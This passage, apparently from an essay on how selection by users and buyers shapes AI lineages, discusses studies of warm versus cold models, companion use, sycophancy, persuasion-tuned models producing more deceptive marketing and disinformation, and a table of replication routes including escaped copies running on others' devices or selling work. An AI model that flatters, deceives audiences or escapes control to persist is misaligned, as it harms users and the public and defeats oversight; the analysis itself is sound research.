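The timing of the choice also matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and friendly for some people and cold and formal for others. After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm AI and grown to like the cold one. Participants found the two equally helpful throughout.

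A developer that collects ratings after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm model a month later. Later ratings would be more accurate, but counting how many users come back could still mislead the developer, because people with the warm AI grew more attached to it and more interested in AI companionship, with no measurable benefit to their mental health or social lives. About 23 percent of all participants wanted their AI more over time while liking it less. People found moderately warm versions most appealing and were put off by the warmest, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an AI can flatter users too much.

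Longer studies of companions are less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people partly explained the link. But the study did not assign users at random, and nearly two thirds of them did not take part in the second survey. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that the effects of companions vary with age and patterns of use, and that companions can relieve loneliness, especially for isolated people. Some users therefore benefit from the assistant they enjoy.

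In Lo and Zhao's terms, sycophancy is a failure of targeting. Suppose an institution supports 95 percent of the AIs it classes as helpful and 5 percent of the rest, but flattery leads it to misclassify 20 percent of all AIs. Its targeting accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.77. In the worked example, that is slightly too low for selection to favour any helping through restoration alone. If most users preferred a flattering AI to a more helpful one, accuracy would fall below one half, r would be negative, and helpful lineages would lose support in addition to what they give up by helping.

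### Buyers who are not the people affected

Users at least experience the assistant they choose. The sister in the quarrel may lose an apology because of an assistant she doesn't experience, and she has no say in which AI the user keeps.

The same problem arises when firms buy AI to use on other people. A landlord who uses an AI to screen tenants might renew the subscription because the tenants it picks pay on time. An applicant it wrongly rejects cannot cancel that subscription. The landlord may be excellent at choosing which AI to keep, since unpaid rent is easy to notice, but those choices favour AI that helps landlords.

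In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win over simulated audiences for sellers, political candidates and social media influencers. The table compares the clients' gains with what the audiences got.

| Client | Gain for the client | Change in what the audience saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | 6.3 percent more sales | 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing |
| Candidate | 4.9 percent more votes | 22.3 percent more disinformation |
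| Influencer | 7.5 percent more engagement | 188.6 percent more disinformation |

This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so real people might be harder to fool. But the experiment shows how an AI lineage could persist by serving its clients well while harming a larger number of people.

### Several assistants for one user

In the model by Leeks and colleagues, horizontally transmitted symbionts help their host less when more founders (k) share it. A person with five AI assistants might fare badly for the same reason.

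*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its mathematical model has one user and several AIs, each with somewhat different aims from hers. If her aims are close to some weighted average of theirs, competition among them can serve her almost as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. For example, she might want a hotel that is both cheap and comfortable, while one AI favours cheap hotels and another favours luxury. This condition is easier to meet when more varied AIs are available. A similar result holds if she tries all the AIs and keeps the best one.

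Unlike the hosts in Leeks and colleagues' model, which cannot dismiss a symbiont, a user can dismiss an assistant. But the biological problem still arises when assistants share the benefits of helping. Suppose one of five assistants improves a user's finances so much that she spends $10 a month more on AI, divided equally among them. The helpful assistant gets only $2, and the other four share the remaining $8 without having helped. If it were her only assistant, it would get the full $10.

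Competition also fails when all the assistants are biased in the same direction. If two assistants both earn commission from the same expensive hotel chain, no average of their aims comes close to the user's. Sycophancy could be such a bias, since Cheng and colleagues found it in all the leading models they tested.

### The routes compared

For the best candidate host on each route, the table shows whose success the lineage's persistence is tied to. The last column rates the coupling to that party, who may not be the user. A dagger (†) marks an inference. The other entries follow from definitions or published accounts. Nobody has measured the strength of coupling for any of these routes, so all the ratings are inferences.

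| Route | Descent sense | Symbiosis sense, with the best candidate host | Whose success persistence follows | Strength of coupling, and why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents copy their AI to their children, under Rainey's imagined rule | Vertical | Vertical; the family | The family's, measured in children | Strong†: a family without children makes no new copies |
| A firm passes its privately tuned model to firms it founds | Vertical | Vertical; the firm | The founding firm's | Strong for the firm's own changes†, weak for the original model†: strangers can also get the original |
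| A developer trains its own successor | Vertical | No new host; the developer carries on† | The developer's | Strong for the lineage†, weak for any one habit†: revenue pays for the successor, but training decides what it keeps |
| A developer runs more copies for new users | Vertical | Horizontal; the users† | The developer's, and the users' as far as they keep paying† | Moderate†: demand sets the number of copies, but people can want an AI that doesn't help them |
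| A rival distils the model | Partly vertical: the weights usually come from the rival's own model | Horizontal; the rival developer† | Either company's† | Moderate†: the trait can survive if one of the two fails |
| Strangers download open weights | Vertical | Horizontal; the downloaders† | No one's in particular† | Weak†: other copies remain when one user fails |
| An escaped copy runs on other people's devices | Vertical | Horizontal; the owners† | The owners', but only enough to keep the devices running† | Weak†: it can move on before an owner's fortunes matter |
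| An escaped copy sells useful work | Vertical | Horizontal; the customers† | The customers'† | Strong while useful work pays best†: it has no other income |
| One user keeps a persona going for months | Vertical only if each new model descends from the last | No new host; the user† | The user's, but only enough to keep talking† | Moderate†: the user's attachment can outlast any benefit |
| Users spread a persona through posted text | Usually horizontal: the models need not be related | Horizontal; the readers who try it† | No one's in particular† | Weak†: a single upload may be enough |
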